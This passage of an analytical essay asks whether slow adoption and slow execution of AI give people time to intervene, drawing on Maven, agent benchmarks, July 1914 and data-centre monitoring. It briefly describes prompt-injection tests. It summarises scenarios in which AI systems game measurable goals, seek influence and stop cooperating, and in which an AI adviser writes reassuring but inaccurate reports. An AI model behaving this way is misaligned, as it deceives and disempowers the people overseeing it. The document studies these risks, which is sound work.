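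In his memo, Feinberg promised that formal status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. The memo came nine days after the war began, so these arrangements followed wide use in combat, though Maven may have been tested earlier. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the hurried transition had probably left security flaws. The memo also lets officials change the timetable if a transition task would interfere with delivering Maven to the forces, which suggests that the Pentagon puts continued use ahead of completing the transition on time.

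### How far capability has moved ahead

AI systems have improved much faster than organisations have adopted them. In the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of about 39 percentage points in 13 months. Use of AI by American businesses rose by about seven percentage points in 11 months.

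The two measures are too different to compare precisely, but their direction matches Anthropic's finding in early 2026 that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. Some of this lag is sensible, because when an agent succeeds on only 41% of projects, an employer who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

Fast improvement also makes reviews go out of date. In the same November results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A firm that spent six months reviewing one of those models could finish with a model half as capable as the best available. It can start again, keep the older model or shorten its reviews, and a firm with strong competitors will be tempted to shorten them.

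### Whether the lag would slow a conflict

The lag can slow a conflict only if something keeps agents out of the systems that matter. Integration is one barrier, since an agent can't move a bank's money until someone connects it to the payment system and gives it an account. Liability adds to the delay, because managers who may have to answer for an agent's mistakes have a reason to wait. The FCA said it would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the FCA had also set out expectations for technology companies whose agents arrange loans, payments or investments, and which could fall under financial regulation.

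Slow adoption by most firms seems to restrain AI rivalry less if the fastest adopter sets the pace. About 100 firms completed the British survey, so the 2% that give agents high autonomy are about two firms. They may use those agents only for low-risk tasks such as matching invoices. But one badly updated server nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, so low average autonomy is not very reassuring if one of the two firms trades on a large scale.

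Reviews may also be less thorough than they look. 凤凰网 reports that 81% of the British firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about the safety of outside AI systems, and only 24% said they understood those systems in depth. Such firms may not notice when a supplier changes a default, and many of them could share a supplier.

The lag's biggest weakness as a brake is that most of the delay comes before the first use. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to connect an agent to its payment system, three months to review its security and a day to change its permissions. Starting from nothing, it needs about 15 months. If the agent already prepares payments for a person to approve, the bank can let it pay by itself after a three-month review, or the next day if managers skip the review. A survey taken just before the change would still have counted the bank as cautious. Maven is in a similar position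 wherever it is already linked to weapons, since an order and a software change could remove the clicks. A government could withdraw the authority just as fast, provided its rival had done the same or it was willing to act more slowly than its rival.

The lag in letting AI systems act slows some moves more than others. Software engineering makes up nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's service for developers, and it is also the work closest to a cyber attack. Far fewer agents work in factories and supply chains, so firms there would have to do the slow work of connecting agents before they could give them more authority.

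### Slow adopters as targets

An organisation does not slow an attacker's AI systems by withholding authority from its own. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to reach a firm's backups, and the firm's AI agent detects the intrusion after one minute. The agent stops the attack if it is allowed to disconnect a machine by itself. If the same agent has to wait 45 minutes for an engineer to wake up and approve, the backups are lost.

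Letting an AI agent disconnect a machine is fairly safe, because someone can reconnect it later. But an attacker who learns what triggers a disconnection could fake the signs of an intrusion and get the agent to disconnect a hospital's or bank's computers. The firm would need to limit how many machines the agent can disconnect at once, which would also limit the agent's response to a real attack.

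Small firms may be the most exposed. About 21% of American businesses with five to nine employees were using AI in the autumn of 2026, roughly half the rate of the largest firms. Some small firms supply larger companies, and an attacker can reach well-defended victims through one supplier's software, as happened with NotPetya.

Adopting agents also creates a security risk, because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file and trick an agent into following them. A testing company hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against each model. About 6% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic review on, and none worked against three Claude models with their own automatic review on. OpenAI has since updated its review, so the comparison may be out of date. A firm without agents avoids this risk but keeps its slower defences. It is probably safest to give defensive agents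 narrow authority early and to move more slowly with agents that can spend money or change important systems.

### Signs that the brake is weakening

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how freely it can act. Figures on what firms and states let AI systems do, and on the consequences, would be more useful.

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of a weaker brake |
|---|---|---|
| British financial firms that give agents high autonomy | 2% | A rise among firms that trade or move large sums |
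| British financial firms that expect agents to carry out trades within a year | Under 10% | A jump between one survey and the next |
| Actions through Anthropic's developer service that look irreversible | 0.8% | A rise while human involvement falls |
| US firms' use of AI in production, distribution and sourcing | Among the least common uses | Agents there that place orders or control machines |
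| Human selection of targets in Maven | Still required | An order that lets it act on its own suggestions |

Firms' own forecasts may give some warning of how quickly they will let AI systems act. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Nobody has shown that firms can forecast how much authority they will give AI as well as they forecast their use of it. In October 2026, the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI to comply with an executive order, which may make later answers harder to compare with earlier ones.

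The most direct measure would be how long after a model's release large organisations let it act without approval, and companies such as Anthropic could publish this figure. The public may learn only afterwards that armed forces have let a model act this way. A government that waives a review during a crisis and never restores it would also have less to slow its use of AI in the next crisis, even if no survey recorded the change.

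## Whether slow execution gives people time to intervene

Even if a government lets an AI system choose its moves freely, trains, ships and building crews may need months to carry them out. A plan that the system chose in ten seconds then leaves everyone else months in which to object. That time is useful only if four conditions hold:

1. People can see the move while it is under way.
2. They understand what it is for.
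3. They can still stop it at a price they would accept.
4. Somebody with the power to stop it is willing to do so.

People can't intervene against an intruder's hidden access to a power company's network, because nobody sees it. Even when a move is visible, people need time to work out its purpose and agree on a response while they can still stop it. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to build a weapons factory. If its neighbours spot the site after three months, work out its purpose after nine and can no longer stop it easily after ten, they have one month to agree on a response.

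### July 1914

The crisis that led to the First World War ran from 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, to 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. The armies were slow to mobilise. *The First World War* (Rauchensteiner, 2014) says that Austria-Hungary's large units could not operate until 15 to 18 days after mobilisation began. Germany needed 280 trains for each army corps, according to HistoryNet. Yet Germany declared war on Russia only two days after Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July.

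The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed mobilisation plans for the First World War, which he called "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted by Derrick in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Germany's plan shows how slow armies could still leave diplomats little time. The German army was to defeat France before Russia finished mobilising, so each day of Russian preparation reduced Germany's lead. On 29 July, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, warned the chancellor that the military situation was getting worse by the day, in a memorandum published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914). Russia's slowness gave Germany a reason to attack early, so the time for diplomacy depended on how long the German generals would wait.

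Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, doubts that events simply overwhelmed the politicians. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum on "New Light on 1914?"* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he argues that leaders understood the risks they were taking. The Russian government decided on far-reaching military preparations on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret. It would have had no reason to hide them if it had thought them harmless. Trachtenberg calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut off negotiations "largely correct". But he adds that governments had begun to look for a compromise only because military preparations had made war likely. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, after learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, the German chancellor demanded that Austria-Hungary negotiate.

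So the timetables did shorten the time for diplomacy, but the leaders who set them in motion mostly knew this could happen. The crisis met all four conditions poorly.

Other governments could not see the first moves. Austria-Hungary and Germany planned the ultimatum to Serbia in secret and timed its delivery for just after the French president left Russia by ship, according to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*. Serbia received it on 23 July, 25 days into the 37-day crisis.

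Russia's military preparations were hard to interpret even when they were visible. German intelligence learned of them, but an army preparing to fight looks much like one that is bluffing. Trachtenberg writes that until 29 July 1914, German leaders thought the Russians were bluffing.

Stopping or redirecting troops was also harder than the generals had promised. Rauchensteiner reports that Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had repeatedly said he could halt or reroute troop trains until the fifth day of mobilisation without losing much time. When he needed to redirect an army from Serbia to the Russian front, the railway office said it needed 24 hours to work out the changes, and mobilisation against Russia could not start before 4 August. Much of that army travelled to the Serbian border anyway and reached the Russian front late.

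Above all, the people who could have stopped the war did not want to do so on the available terms. A country that halted alone would have been exposed to neighbours that carried on. Some leaders also thought it was a good time to fight. In the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because Russia was getting stronger. If he is right, another month of talks would probably not have helped. A rival that sees American missile stocks recovering year by year could reason the same way.

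### What outsiders can see of a building site

A large building site gives much more warning than an army did in 1914. The big AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains what outsiders can learn about a data centre while it is being built. Free satellite images show when crews clear the land and add roofs. Sharper commercial images show cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In the United States, builders normally need an air-quality permit for the generators, and the application often includes blueprints and the owner's name.

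Power estimates based on cooling equipment, like the one for Huawei's Horinger site, can be quite accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI believes that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But when researchers mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size.

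By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss, so a builder who wanted to hide a gigawatt could split it among eleven sites of about 90 megawatts, with some loss of efficiency. Permits also help much less abroad, where many governments publish none. The research company SemiAnalysis uses satellite images too, but sells its results to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

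Images reveal much less about what a data centre is used for. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes that the same data centre may run experiments, train new models and serve customers. Researchers sometimes do not know which company uses a site, because rental deals are often secret. A company can also move its chips from serving customers to training within days, so a correct judgement about a site's use can soon be out of date.

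A workshop that assembles drones can look like any other small building, but missile silos are easier to identify because they have few other uses. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. The images could not show how many would eventually hold missiles. The main obstacle to intervening, however, was that nobody outside China had an acceptable way to stop the work, and it continued.

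Building work is easier to halt than a military mobilisation. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin data centre in January 2025. Such a pause is expensive and delays the project, but it does not leave the builder open to invasion the next week. Anyone who wants to force a pause still needs authority over the site, and builders can choose places where approval is easier to get. TechSpot reports that, according to Epoch AI's researchers, xAI put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2, near Memphis, possibly to get faster approval. A foreign government cannot refuse a permit, but it can bargain, cut off supplies or attack.

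### Replanning every minute

A slow operation doesn't have to follow its original plan. Over 30 days, a committee that meets weekly decides about four times. An AI system that replans every minute does so

$$30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43{,}200 \text{ times}.$$

If a committee meets weekly and an AI system completes a round of planning every minute, the system has 10,080 rounds between meetings. If the committee blocks one of the system's suppliers, the system may have placed the order with three other companies by the next meeting, and the committee would have to start again.

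Most of those planning rounds would change nothing. A new plan is useful only if the planner has learned something since the last one and can still act differently. If a convoy can change its destination at only six points in a 30-day voyage, the AI system gets at most six useful decisions, compared with the committee's four, although it plans more than ten thousand times as often. If it were directing a thousand delivery trucks that can turn at any junction, it could use nearly every round.

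The German Kaiser ran into this limit on 1 August 1914. He wrongly believed Britain had offered to keep France neutral, and asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, because the arrangements had taken a year. According to HistoryNet, General von Staab, who had run the army's railway department, claimed after the war that he could have moved a million men east in ten days. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and nobody tested the claim. Even if he was right, and a computer had rewritten the timetable in a minute, the trains would still have taken ten days to move the men.

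Faster planning might still have helped the Kaiser, because a leader who can get a workable alternative within minutes depends less on a general who insists that only one plan exists. Fast replanning therefore makes some moves easier for a leader to stop, as well as harder for others to block.

Committees can also meet more often in an emergency, as American officials did over the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Their interventions are most effective against something the AI system cannot replace. If they block one of 50 shipping companies, it can switch to another, and they may gain a few hours. Blocking the only firm that makes an essential machine stays effective however often the system replans, at least until someone else builds the machine.

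### Many slow moves at once

People might also lose track of events because there are too many moves to follow, even if each is slow. In that case, measuring delay would not show whether people can keep up.

Suppose AI systems in an industry start 10,000 changes a month, such as new contracts, and each takes six months to have any effect. A regulator has 20 reviewers, who each check four changes a day for 20 working days a month. Together they can check 1,600 changes a month, or only 16% of the total. If each change took a year to have any effect, they would still check only 16% in the long run, because the extra time does not add reviewers. Checking changes one by one also misses their combined effects. Just 100 changes form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might do harm that neither change would do alone.

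Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of control in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In his scenario, developers train AI systems to achieve what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, when people want something harder to measure, such as safety. At first, both improve. As the systems get better at improving the figures, people find it harder to tell what is really happening and to correct it. Christiano also described a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence stop cooperating when society depends on them.

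Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, put more emphasis on competition in a 2021 post about "multipolar failure", meaning failure in a world with many powerful AI systems. In one of his stories, companies automate their management one after another and start trading mostly with each other. They outgrow companies run by people, and nobody can tell anymore whether the arrangement serves humans. Eventually it uses up resources that people need to survive. Christiano replied in the comments that he would blame such an outcome mainly on AI systems that were not trying to do what their owners wanted. He thought that systems that did try could warn their owners and help them reach agreements with competitors.

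Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to culture and government. Companies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that small disruptions could weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. People would then have years to act, but little would seem urgent until very little time remained.

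These are arguments and stories, and nobody has measured such a process from start to finish. But they describe a plausible way for slow moves to fail to meet the conditions. Each change may be visible while nobody understands the combined effect. Stopping gets harder as people come to rely on the systems, and somebody profits from each step.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a gradual trend may stop or reverse. He expects that the approach of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

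The local votes against American data centres support Jedlička's objection, since voters acted years before most of the harms that Kulveit and colleagues fear. However, the voters were opposing large buildings that affected their water and electricity bills. It is harder to campaign against 10,000 separate contracts, and a strike does little to a company that no longer needs workers. The objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, and the conflicts Jedlička predicts could be harmful too.

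### Using AI to keep up

People can use AI to follow what other AI systems are doing. Epoch AI's researchers already use AI to search local permit databases, though they still do some of the inspection by hand.

In the regulator example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 monthly changes are dangerous. Reviewers who pick 1,600 changes at random will see about 16 of the dangerous ones. If an AI system first screens all 10,000 and flags 1,000, including 95 of the dangerous ones, the same reviewers have time to check every flagged change and will see 95 dangerous changes instead of 16.

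The improvement depends on access, because the screening system can't assess a contract that two companies keep secret. It also depends on which moves the system misses. The five misses may do limited damage if they are accidental, but a rival that learns how the screening works can design its most harmful moves to get through.

The system's reports also have to be accurate. Christiano's worry about easily measured goals applies to AI advisers too. If developers train an adviser on how satisfied officials are with its reports, it may learn to write reassuring ones. Officials can check some of its claims, for instance by sending an inspector to a random sample of sites, but a claim that a thousand contracts are harmless in combination is much harder to check.

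Better information would do less to make leaders willing to act. An AI adviser in 1914 might have told the German chancellor a week earlier that Russia was not bluffing, and he might then have pressed Austria-Hungary to negotiate while there was still time. But it could also have told him that Germany's chances of winning were getting worse every year, which his generals already believed and saw as a reason to fight.
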